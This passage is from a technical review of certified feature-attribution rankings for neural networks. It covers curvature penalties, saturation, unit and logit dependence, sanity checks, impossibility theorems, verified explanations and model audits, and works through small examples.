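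### Curvature penalties and adversarial training

Dombrowski and colleagues reduce curvature with weight decay (which penalises large weights), softplus activations, or a direct penalty on the Frobenius norm of H. Computing H in full would take one backward pass per pixel, so they estimate its norm by multiplying the gradient by a random vector and differentiating the result, which takes two passes. On CIFAR-10, all three methods made explanations change less under random noise, and combining them worked best.

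Lower curvature enlarges a ranking's certified radius only if the gaps shrink by a smaller factor. In the eight-layer example, reducing every weight norm from 2 to 1.8 lowers the curvature bound by 79%, which would increase the radius nearly fivefold if the gaps stayed the same. But if training scaled all the weights down, the gradients and their gaps would shrink by about 57%, so the radius would only roughly double.

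Adversarial training is a less direct method. At each step, it searches a small box around every training image for the change that most increases the loss, and trains the network on the altered images. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) found that this made saliency maps sparser and more stable under random noise. But the maps became less stable relative to the network's outputs, because they could change noticeably even when the outputs hardly did. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, their measure of this instability rose from 11.0 to 13.1 for plain gradients. Blurring the network's early feature maps during adversarial training reduced it to 11.8.

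Their theoretical analysis covers a single layer that applies one smooth function to a weighted sum of the inputs. Like Ghorbani and colleagues' single-neuron calculation, it does not explain changes in the order of the scores.

Theory for two-layer ReLU networks may explain why adversarial training produces sparser maps. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, 2026) studies a loss closely related to adversarial training in an ℓ∞ box. As the data and the network grow and the box shrinks at suitable rates, training selects an optimal classifier with a small average sum of absolute derivatives. Penalizing a sum of absolute values tends to push many of those values to zero. This sparsity could widen the gap at the top-k cutoff if k matches the number of features that still matter, but it would create near-ties among the rest.

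### The cost of an easier network

A linear classifier with distinct weights has the easiest ranking to certify, because its gradient is the same at every input. When Wicker and colleagues applied an extremely large penalty on a two-dimensional problem with curved classes, training produced a linear classifier.

Flattening the two-neuron network can enlarge a certified region. Suppose training reduces the second neuron's outgoing weight from 3 to 0.9. The gradient where that neuron is on changes from (2, 4) to (2, 1.9), so feature 1 now ranks first on both sides of the kink. At (1, 0.5), the stable radius rises from 0.5 to about 1.12, the distance at which the first neuron can switch off. The new ranking is correct for the new network. But if the original function was correct for the data, the output at (1, 2) should be 7 and is now 4.9, because the new network lacks the second feature's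 steep effect, which is therefore missing from the explanation too.

The loss of accuracy can be large. In Bhusal and colleagues' tests, adversarial training lowered ordinary accuracy from 90.9% to 80.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 96.3% to 70.8% on ImageNette. Adding blurring lowered the ImageNette figure further, to 66.6%. In *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, Heo, Piratla and colleagues report that methods that train a network's explanations to match human ones need strong smoothing, which also hurts performance.

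R2ET seems to reduce performance less, partly because Chen and colleagues reported only models whose AUC was within about 0.02 of ordinary training, apart from the curvature-only BP model. AUC is the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Any measure of stability should be reported alongside accuracy. For example, the Bank model's top eight features were perfectly stable, but ordinary training on that dataset reached an AUC of only 0.64, and guessing gives 0.5.

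Faithfulness, the degree to which an attribution reflects what the output depends on, must be measured separately. Chen and colleagues measure how much the prediction changes when the highest-ranked features are removed, and how well those features alone preserve the prediction. They report that R2ET's explanations are faithful by these tests.

Wicker and colleagues altered training labels to make networks biased and measured the sensitive feature's share of the total absolute gradient. That share was higher with their training method than with others, which they interpret as better detection of bias. But each method produces a different network, and the networks trained with their method may have relied more on the sensitive feature. Removing or changing that feature in the inputs and comparing how much each network's output changes would help distinguish the two explanations.

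## What a certified ranking shows about importance

Suppose a certificate proves that x₂ ranks above x₁ throughout a region, and a reader concludes that x₂ mattered more to the prediction. The reasoning is roughly this:

1. The order of the scores is the same at every input in the region.
2. Each score measures local sensitivity, meaning how fast the output changes when that feature alone moves slightly.
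3. Local sensitivity is the importance the reader cares about.
4. Therefore the ranking explains the prediction.

A certificate proves only that the order of the features stays constant within the certified region. Plain gradients, by definition, rank features by how sensitive the output is to them, but not every attribution score does. Even in functions simple enough to check by hand, the feature with the greatest sensitivity can fail to be the most important.

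### Equal changes inside the region

A certificate for signed gradients does constrain the output itself. Suppose it shows that the derivative for feature i exceeds the derivative for feature j by at least m throughout a box. Then raising feature i by t leaves the output at least mt higher than raising feature j by t, provided both new inputs lie in the box. This holds because, on the straight line from the input with j raised to the input with i raised, feature i rises and feature j falls at the same rate, so the output rises by at least m per unit increase in feature i.

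In the three-input network, m is 1 for the first two features. Raising feature 1 by 0.1 gives an output of 1.5, and raising feature 2 by 0.1 gives 1.4.

A ranking by absolute gradient does not guarantee this. In the earlier function 5·max(0, x₁) − 2x₁ + x₂, the derivative with respect to x₁ is −2 or 3 and the derivative with respect to x₂ is 1, so feature 1 ranks first on both sides of the kink. But if x₁ starts at −0.3 and rises by 0.5, the output falls by 0.6 and then rises by 0.6, for no net change, while raising x₂ by 0.5 adds 0.5. If a proof also shows that the derivative for the higher-ranked feature i keeps its sign, feature i can both raise and lower the output further than feature j can with moves of the same size.

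### Saturation

The guarantee covers only changes that stay in the region, and the changes people ask about are often larger. Take

f(x₁, x₂) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x₁) + 0.1x₂

at (2, 1), where the output is 1.1. Whenever x₁ is above 1, the gradient is (0, 0.1). A certificate therefore proves that x₂ ranks above x₁ for any ℓ∞ radius below 1. Yet setting x₁ to zero lowers the output by 1, and setting x₂ to zero lowers it by only 0.1.

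The proof is correct, but the first term levels off at x₁ = 1, and setting x₁ to zero changes x₁ by 2, which takes the input outside the box. Any box with a radius above 1 contains points where the gradient is (1, 0.1), so the ranking reverses at those points.

One reply is to rank features by the effect of a finite change. Let the removal score of feature i be the drop in output when a chosen baseline value replaces x_i. The difference between two removal scores is

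R_i(x) − R_j(x) = f(x with feature j replaced) − f(x with feature i replaced),

because f(x) cancels. A program can certify this order by bounding the difference between two outputs of the same network, without computing a gradient.

With a baseline of zero, removal ranks x₁ above x₂ in the example for every radius below about 1.73. Integrated gradients gives the same scores as removal because the function is a sum of separate functions of each feature. At a radius of 0.9, a gradient certificate proves that x₂ ranks first and a removal certificate proves that x₁ does, because the two methods measure different properties of the same network.

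Removal scores can also mislead, because they test one feature at a time. For max(x₁, x₂) at (1, 1), setting either feature to zero changes nothing, so both scores are zero, but setting both to zero lowers the output by 1. The scores also depend on the baseline, which a certificate has to specify.

### Units

A certified gradient ranking can depend on the units of the features. The function 3x₁ + 2x₂ has a gradient of (3, 2) everywhere, so x₁ ranks first at any radius. Measuring x₁ in a unit half as large doubles its value to u = 2x₁, and the function becomes 1.5u + 2x₂. The predictions are unchanged, but x₂ now ranks first at any radius.

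A gradient ranking compares how the output responds to equal numerical changes in each feature, so it depends on the features' units. In a loan model, recording income in dollars instead of thousands of dollars divides the derivative with respect to income by 1,000 and may move income from the top of the ranking to the bottom. The units also affect the certified region, since a radius of 1 allows income to change by one dollar if it is recorded in dollars, but by a thousand dollars if it is recorded in thousands.

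When a ranking depends on the units of the features, an auditor can state the units and justify them. The auditor could scale each feature by its standard deviation in the data, or by the largest change that a real applicant could make. Removal scores don't depend on the units if the baseline is converted too, because setting income to zero has the same effect whichever unit is used.

Preprocessing can change a ranking of pixels by their derivatives, even though all pixels have the same range. Common ImageNet preprocessing divides the red, green and blue values by 0.229, 0.224 and 0.225, so the relative sizes of derivatives taken before and after this step differ by up to about 2%. That is enough to reorder many near-ties among 150,528 scores.

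### Logits

Classifiers usually convert their raw class scores, called logits, into probabilities with the softmax function, which depends only on the differences between logits. Suppose a two-class network has the logits (x₁, 0). Its probabilities depend only on x₁. Adding 5x₂ to both logits gives

(x₁ + 5x₂, 5x₂),

and every probability stays the same at every input. But the gradient of the first logit is now (1, 5), so a certificate proves that x₂ ranks above x₁ everywhere, although x₂ has no effect on the probabilities.

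Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) point out in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* that adding the same function of the input to every logit can change the logit gradients arbitrarily without changing the classifier's output probabilities. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the effect on VGG19, an image network. The altered logits depended strongly on one corner position of the last pooling layer, which radically changed the Grad-CAM heatmap but left the probabilities the same.

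Nobody adds such a term to an ordinary network on purpose, and logit gradients often do highlight the object in a picture. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest this is because a logit can also serve as an unnormalised log-density, a measure of how typical the image is of its class, and training may happen to bring this density close to that of real images. In their tests on CIFAR-100 with an 18-layer ResNet, training that improved the match made the gradients more structured and explanatory, while training that worsened it made them less so. Improving the match also reduced accuracy from 78.0% to 72.2%. If they are right, a certified logit ranking partly orders the pixels by how much they make the image look more typical, which need not affect the choice between classes.

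Certifying the difference between two logits removes any terms they share. A program can subtract one class's final-layer weights from the other's before the backward pass, as it does with two features' weights to bound a margin. In the example, the difference is x₁ and its gradient is (1, 0).

With more than two classes, the ranking depends on the rival. Let the logits for A, B and C be 0, −3x₁ − x₂ and −x₁ − 2x₂. The gradient of A's logit minus B's is (3, 1), and that of A's minus C's is (1, 2), so x₁ matters more against B and x₂ more against C. The gradient of A's probability is proportional to

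p_B·(3, 1) + p_C·(1, 2),

where p_B and p_C are the probabilities of the other classes. It ranks x₁ first only when p_C is less than 2p_B. This order can change with the input although both logit-difference rankings are constant, so a certificate for the probability also needs bounds on p_B and p_C.

Using probabilities leaves some arbitrariness too. Srinivas and Fleuret show that two networks with nearly equal losses can have very different loss gradients. For example, adding a ripple of 0.001·sin(1000x) to an output changes its value by at most 0.001 but its slope by up to 1. A certified region helps because the ripple's slope swings from 1 to −1 within a distance of about 0.003, so a ranking that depends on the ripple cannot hold throughout a much larger region.

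### Rankings that ignore the network

A ranking can be very stable because it doesn't depend on the network. For example, a crude edge detector could score each pixel by the absolute difference between its value and its right-hand neighbour's. In an ℓ∞ box of radius ε, each score changes by at most 2ε, so two pixels with scores of 0.5 and 0.1 keep their order whenever ε is below 0.1. The certified radius for this pair is more than a hundred times CORGI's 0.0009 for a no-entry sign, and it is the same for any classifier.

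*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) introduced two tests to catch such maps. The first replaces a trained network's weights with random ones, all at once, progressively through the layers, or in a single layer, and compares the maps before and after. For a linear function w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient is (w₁, w₂), so new weights give a new explanation. The second compares maps from a normally trained network with maps from one trained on shuffled labels. The similarity measures included Spearman's rank correlation.

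*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) reports that, in the tests, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM did not depend on the network's parameters or training data. Plain gradient maps changed strongly. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* describes how input times gradient kept the outline of a photographed bird even after randomisation. This is presumably because the method multiplies every derivative by the image. Many methods still produced sensible-looking maps of a handwritten zero for networks trained on random labels, which could do no better than chance. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) reports that only two methods fully passed, and that the numerical measures sometimes detected a change where the maps looked alike.

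Whether an attribution method passes a sanity check depends on the test images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures containing several objects, only one of which determined the label. Maps from a ResNet-18 fine-tuned on this task highlighted only the relevant object, while maps from a random network also covered the others. Both plain and guided backpropagation passed the check. When a picture contains a single object, trained and random networks may highlight the same edges because there is little else to highlight.

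Passing the weight randomisation test is necessary but not sufficient. The gradients in the saturation, units and logit examples would all pass, because they depend on the weights and would change if the weights were randomised.

### What complete attributions can hide

Integrated gradients gives a more useful answer than the gradient in the saturation example, which might be a reason to certify it instead, but there is a limit on what its scores reveal. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this limit for methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the output minus its average over the baseline. It is linear in the sense used here if, when the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP satisfy both conditions.

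The theorem applies to any two ways the output might respond to a feature near the explained input, such as rising and falling. It assumes that the baseline includes some values outside this neighbourhood, and that the model class is rich enough to continue either response with piecewise linear functions, as ReLU networks of reasonable size are. Then, for any attribution value, there is a model with each response that receives exactly that value. In the worst case over all such models, a user who sees only the attribution can do no better than guess which response the model has.

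Two functions show the mechanism. With a baseline of (0, 0), let

A(x) = 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ and B(x) = 2x₁ − 3·max(0, x₁ − 1) + 0.5x₂.

At (2, 1), integrated gradients gives x₁ a score of 1 and x₂ a score of 0.5 for both A and B, because it measures only the net rise from the baseline. But a small increase in x₁ raises A and lowers B, since B rises until x₁ = 1 and then falls.

The theorem concerns the scores at a single input, whereas a certificate depends on the scores throughout a region. The additional scores could in principle help distinguish the two functions, since B's score for x₁ falls as x₁ rises. But the certificates are identical because they include only the order of the scores. In both functions, x₁ provably ranks above x₂ for every ℓ∞ radius below 1/3.

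Real networks might be easier to interpret than the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on eight standard datasets, with ten trained networks for each dataset and 20 test inputs. One task was to tell whether raising or lowering a feature, by up to 10% of its range, would increase the output more on average. Another was to tell whether changing the feature over that range made the output vary by more than it did for 80% of such changes. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as random guessing. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did better on simple tabular data, but on images every method was close to guessing. The failure of gradients on images is to be expected, because a 10% change in pixel values that run from 0 to 1 is far larger than the radii CORGI certified.

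Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for small enough changes, the gradient identifies whether the output is sensitive to a feature. They state the result with one radius for a whole class of models, but the radius has to depend on the model, because a function can be flat at the input and start to rise steeply at any distance from it, however small. For a particular network, bounds on the gradient give such a radius. If the derivative with respect to a feature stays between L and U throughout a box, raising that feature by t within the box changes the output by between tL and tU.

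Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, respond by questioning the axioms. They consider methods that are linear, are complete for a fixed baseline, and give a score of zero to features the model ignores. For a smooth model, they prove that any such method equals the gradient times the distance from the baseline, plus a remainder. If the method also changes continuously with the model, the remainder has a bound that grows with the model's largest curvature. For a linear model, the remainder is zero and all these methods give the same scores. Reducing a network's curvature therefore tends to remove the differences between the methods, including whatever the more elaborate ones were meant to add.

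Their alternative keeps linearity, defines scores for functions that equal 1 inside a box and 0 outside, and builds other models from these functions. With one choice of starting scores and two inputs between 0 and 1, a feature's score is the average output over all values of the other feature. For f = x₁ at x₁ = 0.2, x₁ scores 0.2 and x₂, which the function ignores, scores 0.5. A certificate could prove this order for any radius below 0.3, even though the ignored feature ranks first. Other starting scores give other methods, but the axiom about ignored features seems worth keeping for a ranking.

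### Disagreement between trained models

Two networks can make the same predictions on the training data and still rank the features differently. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are equal in all the training data. The functions 2x₁ + x₂ and x₁ + 2x₂ fit that data equally well. Each has a constant gradient, so a certificate proves, at any radius, that x₁ ranks first in one and x₂ in the other. The functions differ only at inputs where x₁ and x₂ are unequal, and every box contains such inputs even though the training data has none.

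Caraker and colleagues build their impossibility theorem on this kind of disagreement. They call a ranking faithful if it agrees with the order of a model's scores, stable if it is the same for every trained model, and complete if it orders every pair without ties. If one model scores x₁ higher and another scores x₂ higher, a complete ranking must still put one of them first, say x₁. If it is also stable, it puts x₁ first for both models, so it is not faithful to the model that scores x₂ higher.

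The argument is valid, but it uses "complete" and "faithful" in narrower senses than they have elsewhere. "Complete" does not refer to scores adding up to the output. "Faithful" means only that a ranking agrees with the attribution scores, so a ranking can be faithful even when the scores don't reflect what the output depends on. The scores are also global, with one per feature for the whole model, whereas a ranking certificate concerns scores for individual inputs.

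Above all, a "stable" ranking must be the same for every network that training could produce, whereas a ranking certificate covers many inputs to one network. Neither property implies the other. Certificates that also cover changes to the weights, like those of Wicker and colleagues, come closer to showing stability. But the order of the features in 2x₁ + x₂ stays the same if each weight changes by less than a third, so a certificate that allows changes of 2.5% would not cover the model that ranks them differently.

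The theorem assumes that two models with opposite orders exist, which is most of the conclusion, so Caraker and colleagues also argue that training will produce such models. This argument works when swapping the features leaves the distribution of the data unchanged. They state one version for any data with positively correlated features, which is too strong. Suppose x₁ and x₂ have a correlation of 0.9 and the target is exactly 10x₁. A linear model trained to a perfect fit has weights of 10 and 0 from any random start, so the order never flips. For neural networks, they claim the result only where training makes one feature in a correlated group dominant.

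Disagreement still seems common in practice. Caraker and colleagues report unstable attributions in 68% of 77 public datasets. In their two-feature theory, the order of an interchangeable pair flips half the time, which is close to the 48% rate on a breast cancer dataset. They recommend averaging the scores of at least 25 separately trained models and accepting ties between interchangeable features. In the linear example, the average gradient is (1.5, 1.5), so no certificate can order the two features. This is the right result if the question is about the data rather than one network.

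They also mistakenly describe Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist. The theorem is about methods that have both properties.

### Guarantees about the prediction

Some verified explanations do not use attribution scores. A robust explanation is a set of features such that, if their values are held fixed, changes of up to ε in all the other features provably cannot change the predicted class. FaVeX, the algorithm in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, tests features by letting them vary. If a verifier proves that the predicted class cannot change, the feature remains free to vary in later tests. Otherwise, FaVeX fixes the feature at its original value and adds it to the explanation.

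Suppose a classifier predicts "yes" when the saturation function exceeds 0.5. At (2, 1) with ε = 2, fixing x₁ keeps the function at 0.9 or more, while fixing only x₂ lets it fall to 0.1. The explanation is therefore {x₁}, even though the gradient ranks x₁ last. With ε = 1, neither feature can change the prediction, so the explanation is empty. Terms shared by the logits don't affect the explanation, because they cancel when the verifier compares one logit with another.

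The set gives no order among its members, and it may not be unique. If the classifier uses max(x₁, x₂) > 0.5 at (1, 1) with ε = 1, fixing either feature is enough to guarantee the prediction, and the algorithm returns whichever it tests last. The testing order also has a large effect on the set's size. For a small traffic-sign network with two hidden layers of 50 neurons, explanations averaged 852 pixels with the order used by VeriX, an earlier algorithm. They averaged 290 with the order used by its successor, VeriX+, and 287 with one of FaVeX's own orders.

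These methods run on fairly large networks. On MNIST with ε = 0.25, standard robust explanations for a convolutional network with about 230,000 ReLUs averaged 452 of the 784 pixels and took about four hours per image. The verifier found no change of prediction in any of its tests, so all 452 pixels were included because it ran out of time. FaVeX can instead put undecided pixels in a separate group and let them vary in later tests. It then found a change of prediction for 207 pixels, left 249 undecided, and took about 74 minutes per image. These are averages over only three images, and the network's training had already made it robust to changes of 0.2. The radius is still hundreds of times CORGI's, but the guarantee covers the predicted class rather than the order of scores.

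Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, keep a selected set of features, such as the top k, and hide the rest. They then measure how often the prediction stays the same when they reveal up to r randomly chosen hidden features. In one example, a network recognised a loggerhead turtle from the features LIME selected, but revealing three more changed the prediction to a coral reef.

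Testing 150 random additions is enough for an error of at most 0.1 with 90% confidence, whatever the network or the number of features. If none of 22 random additions changes the prediction, the user can conclude with the same confidence that at most 10% of all additions would change it. Jin and colleagues call this certifying hard stability, but they define hard stability as no change for any addition, and a few additions that change the prediction may remain. Their definition also compares predictions only with the one made from the selected features alone, so a selection that leads to the wrong class can count as stable.

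*Towards Robust Saliency Maps* (Le, Gurfinkel and colleagues, 2025) tests whether the map determines the prediction, meaning that every input that produces a given gradient map receives a particular class. A ranking certificate, by contrast, proves something about the scores of nearby inputs. Le and colleagues combined two verifiers, Marabou and CROWN, to prove or disprove their property, and found gradient maps surprisingly effective at certifying the output on synthetic data and MNIST.

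An attribution map can identify the predicted class without showing which features matter to the prediction. If a network's logits are x₁ + 5x₂ and 5x₂, the gradient of the predicted class's logit is (1, 5) for the first class and (0, 5) for the second, so the map identifies the class. Yet x₂ has the largest score in both maps, even though it contributes equally to both logits and has no effect on which class is chosen. The ranking alone does not identify the class, because x₂ comes first in both maps.

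### Using a certificate to audit a fixed model

A ranking certificate is the right tool for determining whether small input changes could reorder an explanation. Sensor noise or image compression that keeps a photograph within the certified region cannot change how the attribution map ranks its pixels, and an attacker confined to that region cannot move a low-ranked pixel above a high-ranked one.

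A certified ranking also suits an audit of one deployed network, such as a lender's model. Caraker and colleagues argue that SHAP audits for indirect discrimination are unreliable when features are correlated, because retraining can reverse the result. But the lender's customers face only the deployed model, and the certificate holds for that model whatever another training run would have produced. The lender needs a new certificate after retraining.

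An attribution score has to measure what the audit is asking about. Suppose a credit model records gender as g = 0 or 1 and includes the term 10·max(0, g − 0.5). At g = 0, the term's derivative is zero within any radius below 0.5, so a certificate can prove that gender never ranks above any other feature there. Yet changing g from 0 to 1 raises the output by 5. To find out how such a change affects the output, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend evaluating the model repeatedly, and two evaluations are enough for one applicant. To cover every applicant in a region, an auditor can bound the difference between the outputs at g = 1 and g = 0 while the other features vary.
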